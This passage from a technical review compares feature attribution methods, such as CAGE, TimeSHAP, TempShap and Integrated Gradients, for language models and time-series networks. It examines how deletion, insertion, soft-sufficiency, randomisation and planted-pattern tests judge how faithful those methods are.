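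Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers routes through one intermediate sentence, A³ covers routes through two, and so on. The series comes to an end because a sentence can only influence later ones. (Walker and Ewetz call the result an attribution graph, but its nodes are pieces of text, unlike the internal units in Anthropic's graphs of replacement models.)

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. One dataset consisted of arithmetic problems with several steps, to which they added irrelevant sentences. Coverage is the proportion of the relevant sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. In the deletion test, they removed sentences from the highest score down and measured how quickly the probability of the output fell, with lower results being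 better. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

| Underlying method | Coverage: prompt only | Coverage: CAGE | Deletion: prompt only | Deletion: CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing sentences | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Context length probing | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ReAGent | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Attention times Integrated Gradients | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

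The first three are perturbation methods. Context length probing measures how the probabilities of all possible tokens change, and ReAGent replaces text with a language model's predictions.

CAGE improved coverage in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and method, by 40% on average. It won every deletion test on these problems, by 16% on average. On two other datasets, one on fact retrieval and one on multi-step questions, it won all 40 of the main deletion tests, by 11% on average.

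The gains were much larger for sentence removal and ReAGent than for the two methods based on Integrated Gradients. But the deletion test probably favours sentence removal, because both replace sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, so the results don't establish that perturbation methods are better for generated text. Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with surrogate methods such as ContextCite.

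Because CAGE makes scores positive and forces them to add up to 1, it cannot show that a sentence made the answer less likely. It can also make weak influence look strong, since raw scores of 0.01 and 0.03 become 0.25 and 0.75. Walker and Ewetz reply that negative scores cancel out and become unstable as they pass through the graph, and that faithfulness got substantially worse when they relaxed these rules.

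A harder problem is that influence does not always carry over from one step to the next. If the model writes "Ann's tickets cost $18" and a later sentence only repeats her name, a graph of whole sentences still gives the ticket price some of the credit for that later sentence. Scoring single tokens would reduce this error but require far more computation. One can also check a particular case by deleting the price from the prompt and regenerating the whole answer, as text-only LIME does. This captures indirect influence without a graph, but regenerated text is noisy.

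## Several variables over time

A model that monitors a machine or a power grid usually reads several variables at once, so its input is a table with a row for each variable and a column for each time step. An explanation has to show which variables mattered and when. A forecasting model that reads 14 weather variables hourly over 24 hours has 336 cells to score and 2³³⁶ possible masks.

Scoring whole rows or columns reduces computation but also changes how the method divides credit. Suppose a model multiplies sensor A's readings at steps 1 and 2 by sensor B's reading at step 2. All three readings are 1 and the baseline is 0. If each cell is a feature, each reading has a Shapley value of ⅓, so A's total is ⅔ and B's is ⅓. If each sensor is a feature, A and B get ½ each, because removing either one returns the output to 0.

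### The right moment but the wrong variable

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 artificial datasets to test whether attribution methods could identify both which variables mattered and when. Each input was a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps, filled with random values from one of seven processes. In most designs, the researchers then added 1 to every cell in a chosen block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block stayed in the middle of the grid in some datasets and moved from sample to sample in others. It covered more than a third of the grid in the easier versions and less than 5% in the hardest.

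The benchmark covers a standard LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis. It tests six backward methods, such as the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and four methods that only query the model, such as occlusion and Shapley value sampling. None of these four fits a surrogate, so the benchmark provides no evidence about LIME or KernelSHAP.

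Most combinations of network and method did badly, even when the network was over 95% accurate, and many results were close to those of random scores. The methods often found the right time steps but then gave high scores to nearly every variable at those steps. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method, and no method was clearly better than the rest.

The same kinds of methods worked much better on an ordinary convolutional network that treated the grid as an image. They also worked on a TCN when the researchers rearranged the grid into a single long series. The problem therefore seems to arise when a network treats time and variables as different kinds of axis. Ismail and colleagues do not settle the exact mechanism. It may partly be that many time-series networks immediately combine all the variables at a step. The gradients for those variables then pass through the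 same units, so a large signal at one step raises the gradients for all of them. That would not explain why occlusion also failed.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, can be added to any attribution method:

1. Blank out one time step, recompute all the scores and add up how much they changed. Repeat for every step.
2. For the steps where the change exceeds a threshold, do the same with each variable.
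3. Multiply the step's total by the variable's total to get the score of each cell.

With the plain gradient on a TCN, rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved. The rescaled maps were still far from accurate, and each one takes many more computations. The second step is also ambiguous. The text describes blanking a variable at one time step, but the formula blanks it at every step. If the formula is right, each variable has a single total for the whole series. A model that used A only at step 1 and B only at step 2 would also get high scores for A at step 2 and B at step 1.

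Later researchers have mostly built new methods instead of repairing these. TimeX, for example, learns which cells to keep. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2020 result as a weakness of saliency maps, but shows that Shapley values for single cells can find both the time and the variable in a simpler test. The test's grid had 192 cells, compared with 2,500 in the 2020 benchmark, so this does not overturn the earlier finding.

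### TimeSHAP

If KernelSHAP alters only a recurrent network's current input and leaves the network's memory of earlier events unchanged, it gives all the credit to the latest event. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) mask the whole sequence instead. They developed the method at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and wanted it to work even when they could reach a model only through an interface.

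TimeSHAP runs KernelSHAP with either events (columns) or variables (rows) as the features, and replaces whatever it masks with average values from the training data. A long account history would still have too many combinations of events, so TimeSHAP first groups the old events together. It splits the sequence into an old part and a recent part and computes exact Shapley values for the two, which takes only four masks. The old part's score is

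φ_old = ½ [ v(old) − v(neither) + v(both) − v(recent) ]

Suppose a model's fraud score is 0.90 with both parts of the sequence, 0.88 with only the recent part, and 0.05 with only the old part or with neither. The old part's Shapley value is then 0.01. TimeSHAP starts with only the latest event in the recent part and moves the split earlier until the old part's Shapley value falls below a threshold. It then treats everything before the split as one feature.

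To score individual cells, TimeSHAP first finds the events and variables with large scores and assumes that the important cells lie where they cross. In the paper's illustration, the input has 60 events and 10 variables. Pruning merges the first 53 events, and two events and three variables are found to be relevant. The six cells where these cross get their own scores. The remaining cells form seven groups, so KernelSHAP scores 13 features instead of 600.

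Both shortcuts rely on totals, which can hide effects that cancel. If one old transaction raises the fraud score by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, the old part may have a score of zero, and TimeSHAP would merge two events that both mattered. A variable that raises the output at one event and lowers it at another could drop out in the same way.

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a model that detects account takeovers. For the accounts the model flagged, pruning could reduce the sequence to 10% of its length, and the latest event contributed only 41% of the score on average, so an explanation limited to that event would have missed more than half of the score. The client's age had a surprisingly high score, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often. This is good evidence that the scores were useful, since they led the team to a problem it could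 confirm independently.

### Groups and single cells

Other methods reduce the grid by grouping neighbouring cells. WindowSHAP scores windows of time, ShaTS can score one variable over one segment, and GroupSegment-SHAP scores groups of related variables over segments. Grouping requires fewer queries, but the score for a whole window or group of variables does not show which variables within it mattered.

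TempShap keeps every cell separate. Its features are the cells, and its payoff is the forecast's accuracy, not the forecast itself:

v(S) = −(y − ŷ_S)²

Here y is the actual outcome and ŷ_S is the forecast when the model sees only the cells in S, with the others filled with training averages. A cell's score is positive if it made the forecast more accurate and negative if it made the forecast less accurate. Because the scores depend on y, TempShap can explain a forecast only after the outcome is known. It is therefore useful for checking a model, but it can't help someone decide whether to trust tomorrow's forecast.

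TempShap uses Shapley value sampling instead of fitting a surrogate. It restores the masked cells one at a time in a random order, repeats this in the reverse order, and averages the two results. For the weather forecaster with 336 cells, each order takes 337 forward passes.

Averaging each order with its reverse can make the attributions exact. Suppose the outcome is 2, the forecast is 0 with both of two cells masked, and each cell adds 1 to the forecast. The payoff rises from −4 to −1 with the first cell and to 0 with the second. Whichever cell comes first gets 3 and the other gets 1, so averaging the two orders gives each cell exactly 2. The average is exact whenever the payoff contains only effects of single cells and pairs, which is always true of a linear forecaster with squared error. For a linear model on weather data, one order and its reverse gave exact values, up to rounding. Two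 unrelated orders took the same amount of computation but had a relative error of 67%.

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues tested whether the method could find a signal they had planted. They trained an LSTM on eight variables over 24 steps, with a target that depended on variable 0 around step 9 and variable 4 around step 17. The table shows the average position of each variable's scores, weighted by their size. PAX-TS is a perturbation method that alters readings at several scales.

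| Method | What it scores | Variable 0 (true: 9) | Variable 4 (true: 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | cells | 9.4 | 16.4 |
| PAX-TS | cells | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | groups over segments | 13.0 | 11.5 |

Scores spread evenly over the 24 steps would have an average position of 11.5, so GroupSegment-SHAP's scores gave little indication of when either variable mattered. PAX-TS did nearly as well as TempShap without calculating Shapley values, so most of the benefit in this test came from scoring single cells.

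Shapley values do have an advantage when variables duplicate each other. In another test, two variables were noisy copies of the same signal, with a correlation of 0.98. Removing one cell at a time credited the pair with about half of its joint contribution to accuracy, because the other copy made up for the missing cell. TempShap credited the pair with 104%. When the researchers scored whole variables instead of cells, the pair got about 3.5 times its joint contribution. They suggest this is because masking a variable's entire history while keeping its near-copy creates very unrealistic inputs.

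The test on real data is harder to interpret because TempShap's advantage depends on how deleted cells are replaced. The researchers trained three types of model three times each on three datasets, then deleted cells in order of their scores. When they replaced deleted cells with averages, as TempShap itself does, TempShap's ranking reduced accuracy faster than one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs and faster than PAX-TS in 24. When they used values predicted from the remaining cells instead, it was faster in only 11 and 3 runs, respectively.

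### GradientSHAP on wind power

A backward method can score every cell without grouping cells first. Southam and colleagues used GradientSHAP on a network that reads 48 hours of data from a wind site and forecasts its hourly power output for the next 24 hours. Each variable therefore has 48 × 24 = 1,152 scores for each 24-hour forecast. They explained 300 samples, using 5,000 background samples for the baseline.

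The latest power reading was the most important input for the first seven forecast hours. After that, the site's identity mattered most, and the month contributed less. Earlier power readings contributed very little. This is plausible, since current output predicts the next few hours well and local conditions may predict the next day better. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues found that recent readings were not generally more important on their datasets, where most of the scores were spread almost evenly over time. The two studies used different data and models, so the difference may be unrelated to the attribution methods.

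The result for site identity deserves some suspicion. Each site has an arbitrary number, which the network converts into an embedding. The software could not calculate a gradient for a whole-number label, so site identity at first got no credit. Southam and colleagues fixed this by adding the gradients of the embedding's components, and site identity then became the most important variable overall.

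They do not report what they multiplied this sum by. If the software used the difference between the site's number and the baseline's, sites at either end of the numbering would tend to get larger scores for no physical reason. Sites 0 and 10 did score higher, and sites 4, 5 and 6 scored lower, so the numbering may explain part of this pattern. A query-based method would avoid this problem because it could give the model a different site number.

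Southam and colleagues checked their scores against what meteorologists know about wind, but did not test faithfulness or run another attribution method on the same network. The study shows that GradientSHAP can handle a forecast of this size, but not that its scores are more accurate than TimeSHAP's or TempShap's.

### Two variables that always move together

Correlated variables raise a more basic problem, which exact calculation does not solve. Suppose that f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and that x₂ always equals x₁ in the data, as with two thermometers on the same pipe. Both variables have a mean of 0 and a current value of 1.

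Suppose only x₂ is known. Marginal Shapley values fill in x₁ without using x₂, so the expected output is the mean of x₁, which is 0. Conditional Shapley values fill in x₁ based on x₂, so x₁ must also be 1 and the expected output is 1.

| Variables known | Marginal expected output | Conditional expected output |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, x₁ raises the output by 1 whether it comes first or second, so its score is 1 and x₂'s is 0. In the conditional version, whichever variable comes first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, matching the marginal scores.

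The marginal values and the gradient show which inputs the model uses. They suit an engineer who wants to know which thermometer the model depends on, because the second thermometer could fail without affecting the output. The conditional values show how much each reading reveals about the output. Someone who can see only the second thermometer learns as much about the output as someone who can see only the first.

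Conditional values can give credit to a variable that the model ignores, which would be misleading in an audit for discrimination. Marginal values depend on how the model responds to pairs of readings that never occur, such as 1 and 0. For example, the functions x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ both equal x₁ on every real input. Their marginal Shapley values are 0 and 1 for the first and 2 and −1 for the second, while the conditional values are 0.5 and 0.5 for both. Southam and colleagues call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and they place GradientSHAP in the first group.

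### Direct and indirect influence

Neighbouring readings of one variable are usually correlated too (autocorrelation), so an early reading can predict the output merely because it predicts a later reading that the model uses. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that the usual attribution methods cannot distinguish this indirect influence from direct use by the model.

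The argument compares two models of a series in which the later reading, x₂, is δx₁ plus random noise. Model A returns βx₂, and Model B returns βx₂ + γx₁, so only Model B uses x₁ directly. A score that measures how far the expected output moves, on average, when one learns only x₁ is proportional to |βδ| for Model A and |βδ + γ| for Model B. If x₁ has a mean of 0, β and δ are 1, and γ is −2, learning x₁ moves the expected output by x₁ in Model A and by −x₁ in Model B. These changes are equal in size, so both models get the same score.

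This is correct as mathematics, but KernelSHAP does not normally calculate that score. It replaces x₁ without changing x₂, so Model A's output stays the same and x₁ gets zero. The paper's experiment confirms this. It also includes a Model C, which returns βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁). On data without noise, the term in brackets is always zero, so Model C gives the same output as Model A on every real input. The paper therefore counts any credit for x₁ in Model C as an error.

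| Method | Model A (should be 0) | Model B (should be positive) | Model C (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and both gradient methods correctly separated direct from indirect influence. The paper also claims that both marginal and conditional Shapley values give credit to x₁ in a model like A, but only the conditional values do.

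Methods from both families fail on Model C, but whether these failures count as errors depends on the question the attribution is meant to answer. Model C does contain x₁, and its output would change if a faulty sensor broke the usual relationship between the readings, which an engineer might want to know.

Another problem with the paper's standard is that it requires a score of zero for any input that adds no information about the output once all the others are known. When two readings determine each other exactly, neither adds information once the other is known, so both must get zero even though the output clearly depends on them. The two thermometers have the same problem.

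Dynamask and FIT, in the last two rows, are designed to keep altered inputs realistic. Dynamask learns a separate mask for each input, with a value between 0 and 1 for every cell and a penalty for keeping too many. It replaces the rest with blurred or locally averaged values instead of a fixed baseline. FIT replaces an observation using a second model trained on the data, then measures how much the original model's predicted probabilities change. Its measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative, so it does not show whether a reading made a fault more or less likely. For example, if the probability of a fault falls from 0.9 to 0.6 without a reading, the divergence is about 0.23.

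FIT and Dynamask both passed on Models A and C. But FIT gave x₁ zero every time, even in Model B, where x₁ mattered, and Dynamask gave it only 0.01 there. A method that always returned zero would have passed the same two tests, so these results only weakly support the paper's view that these methods are the most promising starting point. The paper does not offer a method that meets its own standard.

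### Finding the sensor that caused an anomaly

Conditional replacement makes more sense when the question is which sensor is behaving abnormally. High pressure may be normal when a pump is running fast and a sign of trouble when it is running slowly. Comparing the pressure with all past pressures would miss this difference.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares each sensor with what is normal given the others. For each sensor, the method finds the three normal periods in which the other sensors behaved most similarly. To find them, it compresses the data with either a neural network or UMAP, a technique that keeps similar items close together. It then replaces the sensor's readings with those from each period and averages the fall in the detector's anomaly score. The method queries the detector but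 fits no surrogate to it, so it is essentially occlusion with better replacements.

The main test used a small water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators, where attackers had tampered with known devices. The second used a computer network with 10 variables. The table shows the average share of the true causes that appeared among each method's top three:

| Method | Water plant | Computer network |
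|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.311 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.915 |
| Conditional, neural network | 0.537 | 0.948 |
| Conditional, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.956 |

The conditional versions did best, but KernelSHAP's results look odd because they were no better than chance on either dataset. Picking three sensors at random would score about 0.06 on the water plant and 0.30 on the computer network. ShaTS, also a Shapley method, did far better, so conditional replacement cannot explain the whole gap between KernelSHAP and the conditional versions. The most direct check used the same method with similar normal periods and with random ones. The similar periods gave a cleaner map with fewer false alarms, but Mishra and colleagues present this as an illustration, without recall figures.

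The test also measures whether a method finds the device the attackers changed, which may not be the one the detector responded to. A method could explain the detector perfectly and still score badly if the detector responded only to the consequences of an attack. On the water plant, even the better conditional version had none of the true causes in its top three for 14 of the 36 attacks.

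## Which family describes the model more faithfully

Faithfulness concerns how the model responds to changes in its input, so most tests change the input and measure the output. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP compute their scores the same way. In these tests, occlusion tends to do well and the plain gradient tends to do badly. Integrated Gradients is often close to the best, while surrogates have mixed results. But the ranking can reverse when a test uses different values to replace the removed features, and different methods can do best in tests that remove nothing.

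### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-scoring feature with a baseline value and run the model again.
3. Do the same with the next feature, and continue down the ranking.
4. Plot the output against the number of features removed, and measure the area under the curve.

If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly and the area is small. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores the highest-scoring features first, so the output should rise quickly.

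Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use a single cut-off instead of a whole curve. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output after removing the top k features, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those features. For a faithful attribution, comprehensiveness should be large and sufficiency small.

These tests can disagree even about a very simple model. Take

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 0.7 × min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3x₃

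with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. Occlusion gives the features 0, 0 and 0.3, so it ranks x₃ first. KernelSHAP gives them 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, so it ranks x₃ last.

| Test | Occlusion | KernelSHAP | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: output after each removal | 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 1, 0.3, 0 | lower |
| Insertion: output after each addition | 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.7, 1 | higher |
| Comprehensiveness, top feature | 0.3 | 0 | higher |
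| Sufficiency, top feature | 0.7 | 0.3 | lower |

Occlusion scores best on comprehensiveness, and KernelSHAP scores best on sufficiency and, narrowly, on the totals for deletion and insertion. As in the ContextCite experiments, no method can choose the single most damaging feature to remove better than occlusion, provided the test uses the same baseline as occlusion. Surrogates have a similar advantage when a test measures how well the scores predict the output for randomly altered inputs, as Liu and Zhang's test of ReX did.

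Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, ran deletion and insertion tests on language models. They removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the model's answer differed from its original one. Deletion should therefore produce many changed answers, and insertion should leave few. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages over two sets of film reviews and one set of yes-or-no questions were:

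| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Attention | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.266 | 0.142 |
| Gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.212 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 |

Value Zeroing is a perturbation method that blanks out the model's representation of one token at a time. It did best on deletion, while DeepLIFT, a backward method, did best on insertion. Huang and Chan say that Value Zeroing would in theory be the upper bound if these tests measured changes in probability, because it measures the effect of blanking tokens directly. The tests count changed answers instead, which weakens this advantage. On the yes-or-no questions, DeepLIFT beat Value Zeroing even on deletion, 0.296 to 0.249.

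ReAGent, the other perturbation method, was hardly better than random, though the researchers limited its number of steps to save computation. The experiment did not include LIME or KernelSHAP.

### Tests that keep different amounts of text

Deleting words outright can leave very strange text, so some researchers use softer tests. Soft sufficiency treats each token's score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. It sets the embeddings of the dropped tokens to zero, then measures how far the model's predictions for the next token have moved. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. If blanking the whole input causes a distance of Δ₀, and keeping the sampled tokens leaves a distance of Δ, then

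soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

For example, distances of 0.8 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. Soft comprehensiveness reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring tokens are the most likely to be removed, and divides the resulting distance by Δ₀. Higher scores are better on both metrics.

Huang and Chan found a serious flaw in this test. A method with larger scores keeps more words, which improves its result even if it has chosen the wrong ones. On IMDb film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, with a soft sufficiency of 0.132 compared with 0.089 for Integrated Gradients.

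Their remedy is to raise all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the tokens. Scores of 0.81 and 0.25, for instance, would keep 53% of the tokens on average. Their square roots, 0.9 and 0.5, would keep 70%. The researchers repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and calculated the area under the resulting curve. For Llama-3.1-70B, the results were:

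| Method | Sufficiency: IMDb | Sufficiency: five datasets | Comprehensiveness: IMDb | Comprehensiveness: five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.707 | 0.510 | 0.182 | 0.377 |
| Gradient | 0.704 | 0.603 | 0.165 | 0.385 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.745 | 0.601 | 0.185 | 0.366 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.694 | 0.590 | 0.161 | 0.370 |
| Attention | 0.735 | 0.619 | 0.211 | 0.416 |

On IMDb, the gradient did slightly worse than random scores on sufficiency, while Integrated Gradients did best. The gradient was well ahead of random on average across the five datasets, so the IMDb result doesn't show that it is useless for large language models. Film reviews tend to repeat their verdict, so a random selection of words may often reveal it. The comprehensiveness results are more worrying for backward methods, because random scores beat both Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on average.

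Huang and Chan also tested their own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. It had the highest average comprehensiveness, 0.420, just ahead of attention alone. But they tuned the number of layers it combines for each dataset and model, using the same two measures, which gave it an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

The fix makes the comparison between methods fairer, but an embedding of zeros is still unfamiliar to the model. On the two smaller models tested, most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the tokens. The researchers do not know whether this is because the methods rank the top words badly or because the models need more context to do the task at all.

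### The 2022 benchmark on time-series classifiers

In *Time to Focus* (2022), Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues compared twelve attribution methods on convolutional networks that classify time series. They trained one network for each of six datasets and explained 100 test samples from each, using the methods' default settings. Unlike most such comparisons, theirs included LIME and KernelSHAP.

One test was a form of insertion. It started with a series of zeros, restored the readings in order of their scores, and recorded what percentage of the data it took for 90% of the predictions to match the originals. Lower is better:

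| Method | Heartbeats | Brain recordings | Engine noise | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 32 | 48 | 88 | 20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 13 | 2 | 33 | 11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11 | 63 | 70 | 12 |
| Occlusion | 9 | 16 | 43 | 33 |
| Feature ablation | 6 | 25 | 44 | 26 |
| LIME | 8 | 49 | 79 | 13 |
| KernelSHAP | 8 | 70 | 90 | 16 |

Mercier and colleagues conclude that perturbation methods did better overall. Occlusion and feature ablation beat Integrated Gradients on three of these four datasets and lost to it on hand gestures. However, guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass, did best of the seven methods in the table on three of the four datasets.

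KernelSHAP did well on heartbeats (140 readings) but badly on engine noise (500) and brain recordings (8,928). Its default settings may provide too few samples for so many features. The results therefore reflect how faithful KernelSHAP is as people often run it more than how faithful it could be.

The benchmark also measured sensitivity and infidelity. Sensitivity is how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs:

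infidelity = E[ ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )² ]

where I is a random change to the input. Lower is better for both. On engine noise, the results were:

| Method | Sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.076 | 1.364 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.091 | 1.354 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.037 | 1.373 |
| Occlusion | 0.025 | 1.375 |
| Feature ablation | 0.046 | 1.387 |
| LIME | 0.697 | 1.373 |
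| KernelSHAP | 0.888 | 1.379 |

According to the benchmark's summary, perturbation methods have the best sensitivity. This is true of occlusion and feature ablation, but LIME and KernelSHAP, which the benchmark puts in a separate category, were among the worst. GradientSHAP, a backward method, was just as unstable. All three draw random samples, so much of their instability probably comes from sampling rather than the method family. The sensitivity figures come from only one sample per dataset.

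A method can have low sensitivity without being faithful. Scores that never changed would have a perfect sensitivity of 0 whatever the model did. Dynamask got exactly 0 on every dataset because it pushes its scores towards 0 or 1, yet it was one of the worst methods at restoring predictions. If the model reacts sharply to a small change in its input, a faithful explanation may have to change too.

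Infidelity is closer to the definition of faithfulness, but the methods scored almost the same on it. Across the six datasets, the worst method's error was on average only 7.2% higher than the best method's, and backward methods had a slight lead. The measure could favour either family, depending on the size of the random changes it uses. The gradient predicts the effect of very small changes almost perfectly. With larger changes, a linear surrogate fitted to them has an advantage because it minimises nearly the same squared error.

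### Randomising the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the input. It replaces the trained weights in one or more layers with random numbers, recomputes the scores, and compares them with the originals. If the scores hardly change, they can't depend much on what the network learned in those layers. They may just reflect visible features of the data, such as edges in an image.

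Mercier and colleagues randomised layers one at a time, from the top of the network down, and from the bottom up. For most methods, randomising a single layer produced scores that no longer resembled the originals. The exception was guided backpropagation, whose scores stayed close to the originals when the researchers randomised the upper layers, even though the network's answers depend on those layers. Guided backpropagation therefore partly failed this test, despite doing so well at restoring predictions.

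A related test used a network trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise its training data. That network's attribution scores correlated at only about 0.05 to 0.2 with those from the properly trained network, which suggests that all the methods respond to what a network has learned.

Backward methods with special rules are the most likely to fail the randomisation test, because a rule can discard information from the upper layers. Methods that use only inputs and outputs should pass easily, because randomising the weights changes the outputs. Noise also makes the test easier to pass, and even random scores would pass. Mercier and colleagues take the complete change in LIME's scores after randomisation as evidence that LIME depends directly on the model, but its scores also changed a lot when the network stayed the same and the input changed slightly. The test can therefore expose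 a bad method, but passing it is only weak evidence that a method is good.

### The class and the replacement value

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, investigated whether deletion tests are reliable. They used four datasets, two types of convolutional network, and five attribution methods, all of them backward methods except occlusion. They measured the degradation score, which is the average gap between the output curve when the highest-scoring readings are removed first and the curve when the lowest-scoring readings are removed first, much like the test of DynamicLRP on images. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 means the ranking is no better than its reverse, and a negative score means the reverse would be better.

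The researchers replaced the removed readings in several ways. For one network trained on sensor data from semiconductor production, the choice of replacement changed the winner:

| Replacement | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | GradientSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.024 | 0.079 | 0.044 | 0.050 | 0.278 |
| Average of nearby readings | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
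| Random noise | 0.016 | −0.098 | 0.119 | 0.177 | −0.204 |

Occlusion, a perturbation method, was the best method when the test used zeros and the worst when it used noise. The network, the data and the attribution scores were the same in each row, so the choice of test alone determined whether occlusion appeared far more or far less faithful than the backward methods. Across all the datasets, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP tended to score highest, while the plain gradient's score was often close to zero or negative.

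The results also depended on the class. For a network that classified engine noise into two classes, occlusion had an average degradation score of 0.205 when the test used zeros. Baer and colleagues subtract half the gap between the two classes' scores from this average, which lowers it to −0.001. The sample contained equal numbers from each class, so one class must have scored about 0.41 and the other about 0.

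Their explanation is that a network can learn to associate the replacement value with one class. If a network classifies a flat line as a normal engine, flattening parts of a normal engine's recording leaves the prediction unchanged, whichever parts are flattened. Even perfect attribution scores would then look worthless for that class. This matters most when one class is much more common. In the semiconductor data, for example, 89% of the test set belongs to one class, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect that class. The researchers avoided this by sampling the classes equally, and they recommend reporting each class separately and trying several replacement values.

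### Planted features

Researchers can avoid removing features by creating data in which they know where the important features are. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes software that generates a background signal, such as random noise, adds a pattern that differs between the classes, and records where the pattern is. After training a network on the data, researchers can check whether the highest scores fall on the pattern.

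There are several ways to measure this. The strictest only checks whether the single highest score falls inside the pattern. Another calculates what share of the total attribution falls inside it. A third is the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how many false positions a method includes as it finds more of the true ones. Random scores get a higher area when the pattern is longer, so researchers often rescale the result:

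adjusted area = (area − share of the series covered) / (1 − share of the series covered)

If the pattern covers 40% of the series, a method with an area of 0.7 has an adjusted area of 0.5, while random scores would get 0.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used planted patterns to check the degradation score. They created eight datasets of 150-step series with four kinds of pattern, such as a short pulse or a sine wave. In each dataset, the pattern was either taller or longer in class 1 than in class 0. They applied the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion to two types of network.

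The two measures often contradicted each other. The adjusted area was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was better for class 0 in six. Across individual samples, the correlation between them ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class. With sine waves of different heights, for example, Integrated Gradients on one network had these results:

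| Class | Adjusted area | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (small wave) | 0.170 | 0.551 |
| 1 (large wave) | 0.262 | −0.072 |

The gradient, which usually came last in the deletion tests, was the best of the three methods at finding the planted patterns. Its published adjusted areas average 0.30 over both networks, all eight datasets and both classes, compared with 0.28 for Integrated Gradients and 0.22 for occlusion. In Ismail and colleagues' benchmark with 50 variables, no method was clearly better than the rest, which is further evidence that perturbation methods have no general advantage here.

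Planted patterns are also an imperfect test, because the network may not use the whole pattern. If it recognises a raised section from its two edges alone, a method that correctly scores only the edges will get a low mark. The network may also use something outside the pattern, and Baer warns that such shortcuts arise when the process that generates the data leaves other differences between the classes.

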